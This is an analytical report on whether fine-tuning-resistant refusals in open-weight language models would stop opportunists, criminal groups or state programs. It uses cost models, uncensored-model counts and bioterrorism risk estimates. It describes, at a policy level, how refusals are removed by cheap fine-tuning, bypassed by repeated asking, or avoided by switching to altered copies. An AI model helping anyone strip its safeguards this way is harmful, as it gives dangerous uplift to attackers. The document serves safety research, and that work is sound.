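# Which malicious actors fine-tuning-resistant refusals would actually stop

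## Fine-tuning-resistant refusals and three kinds of malicious actor

A large language model turns a prompt into text by passing it through a network of numerical connections. The strengths of those connections are the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights has the model. Developers produce the weights in two stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in detail (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, the model learns most of what it will ever know from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model. Much of this refinement is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves.

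Refusals come from post-training, in which a developer trains the model on examples until it usually declines requests for, say, working malware or help with culturing a pathogen. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, calls this training "behavioral, not epistemic" because it changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge from pre-training intact. Anyone able to train the model further can therefore reverse the behavior with examples in which it complies, and the model will still have the knowledge to answer. This has taken little effort so far. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) reported that dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes could undo the methods then available.

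Who can fine-tune away a model's refusals depends on how the developer releases it. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it only through the provider's service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. But many providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to an experiment that removed refusals from the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. The provider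 still runs the altered model in such cases and can shut it off.

A durable refusal is a trained tendency to decline harmful requests that survives later fine-tuning. Nobody has yet widely deployed a frontier model with refusals proven to be durable, so any claim about whom such refusals would stop is an inference from related evidence, such as how attackers get hold of models today.

### What a durable refusal is

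Researchers call any change to a model's weights or internal workings meant to remove a safeguard tampering. Fine-tuning is the most familiar form. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives a useful starting definition of resistance to it. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the model's safety score stays high after an attacker fine-tunes the model, across a broad range of attacks. For refusals, the safety score is the share of adversarial prompts that fail to draw a harmful answer. The definition must also require that the model remain useful, since a developer could otherwise pass the test by overwriting the weights with random noise.

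Their method for building such a safeguard rehearses the attack. During training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, checks how the attacked copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy behaves more safely. In symbols, with θ for the weights, the developer looks for the θ that minimizes

λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where E is an average over simulated attacks, L_safety is large when the attacked model misbehaves, L_retain is large when the model loses ordinary ability, and the two λ's set how much each matters.

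The definition covers only a limited amount of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who fine-tunes for roughly 1,000 to 5,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the most a defender can hope for is to make the work "sufficiently onerous". Durability is therefore a matter of degree, and it is best thought of in terms of a model's circumvention cost, which is the money, time and skill it takes to get the refused help out of it. Measured resistance has varied a great deal between methods and attacks. Whether a given circumvention cost deters someone depends on what the help is worth to them and how much money, time and skill the alternatives require.

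A durable refusal leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, so it is different from removing that knowledge. The most promising way to keep the knowledge out is to filter hazardous material from the training data before pre-training. UK AISI, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defenses added afterwards. According to Kim, the filtered models scored near chance on questions about biological risk and stayed well below unfiltered models even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant documents. They could still use hazardous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

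Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering whole scientific domains out of training data builds durable safeguards, but that filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as refusing harmful requests, does not. To restore filtered knowledge, an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Removing refusals only requires changing how the model responds, which is why durable refusals are hard to build.

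Monitoring and bans act on the user rather than the model. A provider can read the requests sent to a hosted model, run classifiers over them and close accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based one 2026 analysis on 13,873 observations of malicious activity by people misusing models. These measures require control over access, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) stresses, and the developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Refusals and missing knowledge are the only protections contained in the weights themselves. A developer can ship a content filter alongside an open-weight model, but the user can switch it off.

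### Three classes of actor

How much a fine-tuning-resistant refusal hinders malicious actors depends on whether they can alter a model, train their own, or obtain a different one. These abilities separate them into three rough classes. Low-skill opportunists are individuals or small groups with little money and little technical training. Organized criminal groups seek profit and can hire specialists, buy computing power and sell tools to others. State programs are government bodies or their contractors, with large budgets and sometimes access to a national AI developer.

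| Actor class | Alter a model | Train a capable model | Obtain another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill opportunist | Only with ready-made tools or instructions | No | Public downloads and ordinary accounts |
| Organized criminal group | Yes, by hiring someone | Small or specialised models at most | Also criminal sellers and stolen accounts |
| State program | Yes | Some can, alone or through a national developer | Also, potentially, theft of a developer's weights |

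Real actors do not always fit one of the three classes. A disaffected machine-learning engineer has almost no budget but could fine-tune a model in an afternoon. A well-funded terrorist organization can hire people but is not after profit. CyberScoop, reporting on a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026, lists a Russian-aligned espionage campaign, breaches by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, and an operation run by Chinese undergraduates to produce software exploits. The undergraduates do not fit neatly into any class. Anthropic concludes in the same report that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. That may well be right about hacking skill, but a lone criminal still does not own a data center.

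*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints a finer scale of five "operational capacity" levels from earlier work at RAND, an American policy research institute. The lowest is about what one person with some security expertise could do in several days with $1,000. The middle level, ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, includes criminal hacker groups and well-resourced terrorist organizations. The highest is 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND built the scale to rate people trying to steal secrets from AI developers. Misusing a model already on one's own computer takes different skills, so the scale gives only a rough sense here of how much actors' resources vary.

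### Four routes to refused help

When a model refuses to help, the user can remove the refusal, get a copy from which someone else has removed it, switch to another model, or train one.

Durable refusals are meant to stop malicious actors from removing the refusal themselves. To remove it, an actor needs the model's weights, some computing power and enough know-how to run a training job or follow someone else's instructions for one.

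Getting an altered copy is much easier. Uncensored models, which either never had refusals or have lost them to tampering, are public and plentiful. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose tags in July 2026 marked them as having had their safeguards removed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, noted hundreds of such variants of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone. To stop a low-skill opportunist, a safeguard therefore has to withstand capable people too, because only one of them needs to beat it and post the result.

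Switching to another model is displacement, and how well it works depends on which other models are available. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), companies' safeguards vary so much that terrorists refused by one model could look for another. Sometimes they would hardly need to switch, because the first model's refusals are easy to get past. When UK AISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long simulated network attack cost about $1.19 to run on that model, against roughly $85 on a comparable hosted one. The Decoder reports that in British and American government tests, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped develop exploits without any pushback.

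An actor who switches models can still get help, though not always the best help. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models it had tested by the summer of 2026 were about four to seven months behind the hosted frontier on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 came out after that comparison and did better than its open-weight rivals, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still places it significantly below the newest frontier models.

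Very few malicious actors can train their own leading model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone willing to accept a weaker model could train one more cheaply on the outputs of an existing model, and no safeguard in the existing model's weights can prevent that. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of protections for image generators, excludes such attackers from its scope for this reason. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since that person could build a model without safeguards.

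### The objection and the reply

These routes support the serious objection that durable refusals would turn away people who pose little risk and barely slow the more dangerous ones. A durable refusal stops only an actor who can't fine-tune a model, can't find and run an altered copy of one good enough for the purpose, can't get adequate help elsewhere and can't train a model. Downloading a file is easy, and someone who can't do it is unlikely to manage the rest of a serious attack, most of which happens away from the computer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges, or help design an experiment without supplying the materials. An actor with the materials, staff and patience can also find someone who knows how to fine-tune. Such actors may already be getting what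 they need. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observes that open-weight models speed up offensive hacking by expert users, even if none can yet run a whole campaign unaided.

Those who disagree start from the fact that doing harm and training models take different skills. A microbiologist with a grudge and access to a laboratory may never have run a training job. She might need advice on one difficult step, and the refusal would withhold the help most valuable to her. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, although they worry about highly motivated actors who have both. They also think that removing a model from a hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though copies remain elsewhere. UK AISI goes further and considers even safeguards that anyone can trivially disable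 useful against unsophisticated actors. If so, a refusal that takes real work to remove should be more useful against them. These are expert judgements, and neither source estimates how many people the safeguards would deter.

Thousands of uncensored copies exist because making one takes little effort. If removing a model's refusals became much harder, fewer people could do it, and there would be fewer altered copies of that model for others to use. People who raise the objection tend to overlook this effect. An opportunist would fall back on older uncensored models and get weaker help. How much weaker depends on the field and on how many other developers keep releasing models that are easy to alter. The protection is fragile, though, because a single capable group could break the refusals and publish the result, which would let everyone else get around them too.

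The reply can hold even if durable refusals don't stop most attackers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. When the potential harm is that large, stopping even a modest share of would-be attackers could justify considerable research effort. It would be worth very little, though, if nearly all of the danger came from groups that could hire a specialist for a week to get around the refusals. The value of durable refusals therefore depends heavily on how closely the ability to get around them correlates with the ability to do serious harm.

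## Cost models: when a harder-to-remove refusal changes what an actor does

A durable refusal works like a price rise on one of the four routes to refused help. It makes removing the refusal more expensive. At first it does nothing to the cost of finding an altered copy, switching to another model or training one. An actor goes without the help only if every route costs more than the help is worth:

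min(C_remove, C_copy, C_switch, C_train) > V

Each C is the money, time and skill a route requires, and V is the most the actor could and would spend on the model's help. V is usually much smaller than the proceeds of the crime, because it depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with their other resources. A fraudster who expects to make $50,000 with a model and $45,000 without it should pay at most $5,000 for its help. A low V makes it easy to stop an actor from using the model, but doing so prevents little harm, since the fraudster can carry on without it.

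Removing a refusal is harder for some people than for others. Someone who can't fine-tune a model has to learn how or hire somebody, and a person planning a poisoning who advertises for a specialist risks an applicant calling the police. Cost models that convert skill into dollars tend to leave out that risk.

The inequality also gives all help the same value, though a substitute model may be worse. A more realistic version gives each route i its own value V_i, and the actor picks the route with the largest V_i − C_i. The refusal stops the actor if V_i − C_i is negative for every route. It delays an actor who still gets the same help but must spend more time or money to get it. It displaces an actor whose best remaining choice is a weaker model. It doesn't affect an actor who can get equally good help elsewhere with almost no time or money.

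### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer releases the best open-weight model available. Removing its refusal costs $50,000, most of it a specialist's pay, and nobody has published a copy with the refusal removed yet. An older uncensored model takes $20 worth of effort to find and set up, but its help is worth less. Training a model equivalent to the new one would cost $50 million.

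| Actor class | Budget for the new model's help | Worth of the older model's help | Best choice before anyone publishes an altered copy | Best choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill opportunist | $2,000 | $500 | Older model (displaced) | Altered copy for $20 (unaffected) |
| Organized criminal group | $200,000 | $80,000 | Remove the refusal for $50,000 (delayed) | Altered copy for $20 (unaffected) |
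| State program | $20 million | $5 million | Remove the refusal for $50,000 (barely delayed) | Altered copy for $20 (unaffected) |

Before the altered copy appears, the criminal group comes out $150,000 ahead by removing the refusal and about $80,000 ahead by using the older model, so it pays the specialist. If removal cost more than about $120,000, the group would switch to the older model. That threshold is the difference between what the two models are worth to the group, and is well below its $200,000 budget. No removal cost would stop the group completely while the older model is available. For the opportunist, any removal cost above about $1,500 has the same effect as a cost of $50,000.

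The result changes if the older model is useless for the task. The refusal then stops the opportunist, and it would also stop the criminal group if removal cost more than $200,000. Whether a durable refusal stops people or only leads them to use another model therefore depends as much on how useful the next-best model is as on the refusal.

Once one person publishes an altered copy, all three actors can get the full help for $20. The state program saves a negligible part of its budget. The opportunist gains the most, because the refusal had kept them away from the new model completely.

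### Who would publish the first copy

The first person to publish a copy of the model without the refusal may be a hobbyist with no harmful aims and far more skill than any opportunist. A high removal cost makes it less likely that anyone will publish such a copy. Suppose N people can remove the refusal, and each has an independent chance p of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one copy appears is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 percent, a copy is practically certain with a thousand capable people, but the chance falls to about 18 percent with twenty. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence favors the defender, because people who break safeguards talk to each other and sometimes pool their money.

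A high removal cost should lower p as well as N. A group that had spent $50,000 would want its money back, and it could keep the weights on its own servers and charge for access. Opportunists would then have to pay the group and risk dealing with criminals, which is a much lower barrier than $50,000 but still a barrier. If the group sold the weights instead, it would lose control of them, since any buyer could repost them. A state program has little reason to share its copy.

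Methods for removing refusals can leak, just as weights can. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proved that a broad class of defenses, those that slow an attacker's training, fails against an attacker who knows enough. Such an attacker can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and the enlargement needed grows only linearly. If a refusal survives mainly because few people know how to remove it, one published explanation could bring thousands of people back into N.

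Even a temporary barrier has some value, though little if nobody uses the delay. If the first copy with its refusals removed takes eight months to appear, opportunists spend those months with a weaker model, and defenders have time to fix software or tighten controls on materials.

### Why training costs set a ceiling

Nobody would pay more to remove a refusal than to train an equally useful model without one. The cost of training such a model therefore sets an upper limit on the protection that any safeguard in the weights can give, even if every developer used durable refusals and nobody ever published an altered copy.

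The true ceiling on an actor's costs is probably lower than the cost of repeating the original training run. Most of the text used to train a general model has nothing to do with, say, writing malware, and a malicious actor needs only the part that does. Training a replacement on the existing model's outputs, which no safeguard in the weights can prevent, would lower the ceiling further.

The cost of training a comparable model is too high to affect what most actors do. Our opportunist can't spend $50 million on a training run, but can get around the refusal for far less with the older model or the published copy. The training cost matters more to state programs and to companies that might train a comparable model and release it.

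The ceiling also falls over time because each dollar buys more computing and researchers find ways to reach a given level of ability with less of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023.

### How durable a refusal would have to be today

A 2026 post on open-weight safeguards and biological risk uses these trends to calculate how much a safeguard must cost to break today. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, keeping the cost above an attacker's budget B for t years requires a starting cost of at least B × r^t. The writer considers an attacker with $10,000 and a period of three years, long enough to put other defenses in place. If only chips improve, at 1.4-fold a year, the safeguard must cost about $27,000 to break now. If better algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, costs fall 4.2-fold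 a year and the safeguard must cost about $740,000 to break now.

More recent work suggests that algorithms may be improving faster than that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k · log F + b

where k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, comparing models of different sizes within each generation, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about six.

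| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Cost to break needed today |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips only, as in the post | 1.4-fold | $27,000 |
| Better chips only, at Epoch AI's newer rate | 1.49-fold | $33,000 |
| Chips and algorithms, as in the post | 4.2-fold | $740,000 |
| The post's chip trend with the central estimate from Ho and colleagues | 8.4-fold | $5.9 million |

The last figure is less exact than it looks. Estimates of k from different Llama generations range from no yearly algorithmic gain to a 50-fold gain, and because the calculation cubes the rate, the requirement could be as low as $27,000 or as high as $3.4 billion. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 results, which account for the top of that range.

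Every target in the table is far above the post's estimate of roughly $200 to undo the best safeguard so far, on a model with seven billion parameters. If the cost of breaking a safeguard rose in proportion to model size, the same safeguard on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $20,000 to break, still less than the lowest target. When the post was written, nobody had published measurements of how the cost scales. It may rise more slowly than model size, since larger models learn from fewer examples and could regain a lost ability with less fine-tuning.

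The price attackers pay to rent computing power can rise as well as fall. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and rentals without a contract sold out. By late November there was a sudden glut, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Such swings could make tampering somewhat more or less expensive for a few months, but they are small compared with the differences between the rows of the table.

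The choice of an attacker with $10,000 to spend is also questionable. The post concedes that the other costs of making a biological weapon may already exclude people with so little money, and that someone who can pay for laboratory work may not be deterred by spending $10,000 to alter a model.

### Whether cheaper training makes tampering cheaper

The two largest figures in the table depend on the doubtful assumption that better training algorithms reduce the cost of fine-tuning by the same factor as the cost of training a new model. Ho and colleagues measured how much computing it takes to train a new model to a given level of performance, but someone removing a refusal starts from a finished model whose size and design are fixed.

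According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined where those gains came from by removing or replacing one modern component of a small model at a time and measuring how much more computing the model needed to reach the same quality. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. When the researchers extrapolated to 2023 computing levels, two changes explained 88 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training text.

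A developer makes both of those choices before releasing a model, so an attacker who has the weights already has the benefits and can't gain them again during fine-tuning. Better optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights, could still help the attacker, but they were among the components that made less than a twofold difference.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the biggest gains from algorithmic progress grow with the amount of computing, so they are much smaller in small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats algorithmic progress as benefiting large runs more, but adds that researchers short of computing power might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. Neither work measured fine-tuning. Gundlach and colleagues' small runs trained tiny models from scratch, so the results are only a rough guide to fine-tuning a large one.

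On this evidence, the chips-only figures of $27,000 to $33,000 are the better guide to how durable a refusal must be as fine-tuning gets steadily cheaper. They don't account for sudden improvements in attack methods. For example, somebody might find an edit to the weights that removes the refusal with hardly any training, and the cost of circumvention would collapse within days. None of these calculations accounts for AI agents that can do the engineering, which reduce the skill an attacker needs.

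The faster rates do apply to the ceiling. If costs fell 8.4-fold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $170,000 in three years and would take more than four years to reach $10,000. Actors with small budgets would probably have to wait longer, because the gains are smaller for smaller training runs. The wait could be shorter for a smaller, specialised model. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, cost about $10 million to train, according to the post. If costs fell 4.2-fold a year, an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years. With cheaper chips alone, that would take almost fourteen years.

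Whether a cheap later model is a good substitute depends on the task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compared developers on a fixed budget with frontier developers whose spending keeps growing. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If P is performance as a function of effective computing and both start from C₀, the question is whether the gap

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

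shrinks to zero as the years t go by, where a is the growth in effective computing that everyone gets and b, which is larger, includes the frontier developer's growing budget. They proved that it always does when performance has an upper limit. When it has no limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log log C under mild conditions.

An explanation of a fixed laboratory procedure can't get better than complete and correct. Cheap models will eventually produce one that good, so a refusal on today's best model can only delay an actor who wants it. Breaking into well-defended networks may have no such limit, because defenders also get better tools and an attacker gains from being ahead of them. For that task, a durable refusal on each new leading model could keep denying attackers help that older and cheaper models can't provide. However, the proof concerns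 the very long run and can't be used to estimate how many years either process would take.

### When one developer leaves durability out

Falling training costs let more developers build comparable models, which creates a single-defector problem. If ten companies release equally good open-weight models and only nine use durable refusals, an opportunist can download the tenth. In the inequality, C_switch stays near zero and the substitute is worth as much as the original, so raising C_remove for the other nine doesn't stop the opportunist.

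*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) points out that new open-weight models arrive every few weeks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Uncensored copies of older models will stay in circulation whatever developers do next, so no future refusal can take away the help those copies provide.

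A durable refusal in the leading open-weight model can withhold at most the capabilities that model has beyond the best easily altered one. If that lead is about six months of progress, the refusal gives about six months of protection at that level of capability. That might be useful against software exploits, which defenders can patch, but much less useful against a weapon recipe that stays dangerous for decades.

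An actor could also switch to a hosted model, although its provider can watch for misuse. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, since no provider is monitoring their experiments. A durable refusal in the open-weight model does not prevent this.

Each developer has a reason to leave durability to others. The extra training costs money. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, the study of image generators, a pass of tamper-resistance training took about four times as long as a pass of ordinary protective training. The developer also risks making the model less useful, and gets little protection while a rival's model is easy to alter. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss after its own tests suggested that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving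 target. Each release raises the level of danger that the next developer uses for comparison, so a series of releases could add considerable risk even though every developer judged its own contribution small.

A national rule requiring durable refusals would not reach every developer. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a blog post on American policy towards open-weight models, Sophie notes that Meta kept its most capable recent model proprietary while Chinese companies continued to publish weights. If the rule applied only to American developers, opportunists anywhere could download a Chinese model instead.

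### How often blocked offenders switch

Real offenders often don't know all their options or choose the best one, although the cost model assumes they do. Criminologists have spent decades measuring how offenders respond to crime-prevention measures. Displacement is a shift to another place, time, target or method. The opposite effect, in which crime also falls in nearby places that the measure did not target, is called diffusion of benefit.

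*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Of the 574 observations of what happened elsewhere, 26 percent showed displacement, where crime moved, and 27 percent showed diffusion of benefit, where crime fell there too. These are shares of observations, so they don't measure how many offenders switched or gave up.

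Later reviews broadly agree that displacement is common enough to take seriously but far from inevitable. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of measures across medium-sized and large areas, found that displacement was not common there. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* seems to point the other way, since 38 of the 69 studies it found showed some form of displacement. The difference may come partly from how studies were counted, because a study with one sign of displacement is included in the 38 even if it found none in several other places.

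The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that researchers may be unable to detect displacement when offenders move to places without data or turn to less visible crimes. Someone who switches from a model that refuses to an uncensored one on a home computer would be especially hard to detect.

Given this research, we can't safely assume that every refused opportunist will find another model. Some people give up when a plan becomes inconvenient, and some may wrongly suppose that every model refuses. But these studies mostly concern physical crime, where switching may mean travelling to an unfamiliar place or learning a new method. Switching models only requires downloading another file, so a larger share of people will probably switch than in burglary, at least among those who know that uncensored models exist.

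## Risk models and past cases: which actors account for the expected harm

How much a durable refusal achieves depends on how much harm the people it stops would have done with the model's help. To compare classes of actor, we can estimate how much harm AI help adds in each:

added harm = N × q × Δp × D

N is the number of people in the class, and q is the share of them who attempt the harm in a given year. Δp is how much AI help raises their chance of success, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. For organized crime and states, N is the number of groups rather than people.

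Δp is the increase in an actor's probability of success from using a model, so someone who would succeed without one adds nothing to this total, however dangerous they are. A durable refusal prevents all of the added harm from the actors it stops and part of the added harm from those it causes to switch to a weaker model.

### Numbers for one kind of attack

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated these factors for one scenario, in which one to five people make and release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The model splits potential attackers by education and counts only those with enough money for the equipment. It compares a baseline with a hypothetical AI system good enough to raise science graduates' chance of making a virus in a laboratory from about 1 to 11 percent. In the model, the same system raises the chance from 20 to 40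 percent for biologists with laboratory PhDs and from 0.1 to 1 percent for everyone else.

Multiplying out the central estimates gives each group's share of the risk:

| Group | People worldwide | Baseline attempts per million people a year | Share of baseline risk | Share of the risk AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 12% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 19% | 67% |
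| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 6% | 20% |

The PhDs account for most of the baseline risk but little of what AI adds. They already have a fair chance of success, so doubling it adds less risk than an elevenfold increase in the non-PhDs' chance, because the non-PhD group is more than a hundred times as large. The scenario also assumes that AI doubles the share of non-PhDs who try, since people are more likely to attempt something they think they can do. Without that assumption, non-PhDs would still account for about 77 percent of the added risk.

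This looks encouraging for durable refusals, because people without doctorates are on average less able to pay for a way around them. But the result assumes an AI system that helps novices a great deal. Righetti chose the 10-point gain as a threshold for concern, and the largest laboratory trial of novices so far found no significant gain in how many finished the work. The estimates are also very uncertain. In the AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.15 to almost 13 percent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave similar central estimates, also with wide ranges.

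Much of the uncertainty comes from q. Public records show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use ricin. If the public record misses that much for a well-known poison, it's a poor guide to how many people would attempt something much harder.

Intent may also depend on what is possible. *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii* attributes the rarity of past attacks mostly to technical limits, and expects that many people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available. jefftk's *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* likewise expects falling requirements for skill and resources to bring in people unlike past attackers. But Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI also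 makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so someone who wants to hurt people has little new reason to choose biology. Refusals therefore keep q low as well as Δp if people hold back because biology is hard, but change little if people hold back because a bomb suits them better.

D is hard to average because a few attacks do most of the damage. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates that a biological or chemical attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Attacks ten times larger therefore contribute about three times as many expected deaths, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest attacks. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, and nobody knows where it ends. If it holds over even part of the range, the people able to carry out very large attacks account for a much larger share of the expected deaths than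 of the malicious actors. Righetti's model gives every group the same D, so it may understate the experts' share of the harm.

### How many steps an attack takes

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simpler model to examine whether an attack is more likely to come from many weak actors or a few strong ones. In the model, an actor must complete every step in a chain to carry out an attack. Actors differ in power, meaning resources and ability. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from low for weak actors to nearly certain for strong ones.

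If f(x) is the share of actors with power x and s(x) is their chance of completing one step, then with n equally hard, independent steps the likely perpetrators of a successful attack are distributed in proportion to

f(x) · s(x)ⁿ

Weak actors are far more numerous, but strong actors are more likely to complete all n steps, and their advantage grows with n. Sandberg and Nelson found that the expected perpetrator of a biological attack is highly powered, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step is the main limit on who succeeds.

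Strong actors can account for a much larger share of successful attacks when an attack requires more steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 50 percent chance of completing each step, and ten strong actors each have a 99 percent chance. If all of them attempt a five-step attack, about 313 weak actors and nine or ten strong ones succeed on average. With ten steps, about ten weak actors and nine strong ones succeed. With fifteen steps, successful strong actors outnumber successful weak ones by about 28 to one.

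Even when an attack takes fifteen steps, AI help can add more harm through weak actors than through strong ones. Suppose a model raises the chance of completing each step from 50 to 75 percent for weak actors and from 99 to 100 percent for strong actors. Weak actors as a group then gain about 0.15 expected successes, and strong actors gain about 0.09. With twenty steps, strong actors would gain more. The class of actors behind most attacks may therefore differ from the class in which a refusal prevents the most harm.

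Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that the steps differ greatly in difficulty. He argues that establishing how a new biological agent would spread in the real world is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. Neither better biotechnology nor AI removes that difficulty, because the information has to come from the real world. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who deliberately set out to do harm could produce a new agent capable of global catastrophe. He also says Sandberg and Nelson attribute most of the danger to the many weak actors, although they found this only for short chains of steps.

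If Montague is right, low-skill opportunists contribute almost nothing to the risk of the very worst outcomes, so stopping them with refusals would do little to reduce that risk. His argument is weaker for smaller attacks because it concerns new agents with global effects, and an attack with a known agent could kill thousands of people without having global effects. He also judges the difficulty of his hardest step rather than measuring it.

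None of this work covers states or large organizations in much depth. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, almauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who warn that the attention to individuals leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". The omission matters because these actors can best afford to get around durable refusals. Righetti cites estimates that Iraq spent about $80 million on biological weapons and the Soviet Union about $35 billion. Iraq could have afforded even the highest cost target in the previous section's table of central estimates, $5.9 million.

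### The dispute over numbers

In 2026, a commenter on a forum post about novices and viruses defended the focus on novices by assuming that one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. The United States has about 300 million people and about 200,000 people with biology PhDs, so this assumption gives 300 novices and 0.2 experts with that intent.

We can work out how dangerous the experts would have to be to outweigh the novices. Writing e for experts and n for novices, experts account for more of the added harm if

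Nₑ · qₑ · Δpₑ · Dₑ > Nₙ · qₙ · Δpₙ · Dₙ

The commenter gives both groups the same q, so N × q is 0.2 for experts and 300 for novices. Experts account for most of the expected harm only if AI help adds more than 1,500 times as much expected harm (Δp × D) when it goes to an expert with the intent as when it goes to a novice with the intent.

That is a high bar, but it drops if experts are more likely to have the intent. By Righetti's estimates, a biology PhD is 30 times as likely to try as someone without a science degree, which lowers the bar to 50. In Righetti's AI scenario, the help adds about 57 times as much to the PhD's chance of success. On those figures, the help adds nearly the same expected harm through each group, and more through science graduates without doctorates than through either. Another commenter in the exchange similarly expected the main gains in 2027 and 2028 to go to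 people who have a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry and are good at using AI.

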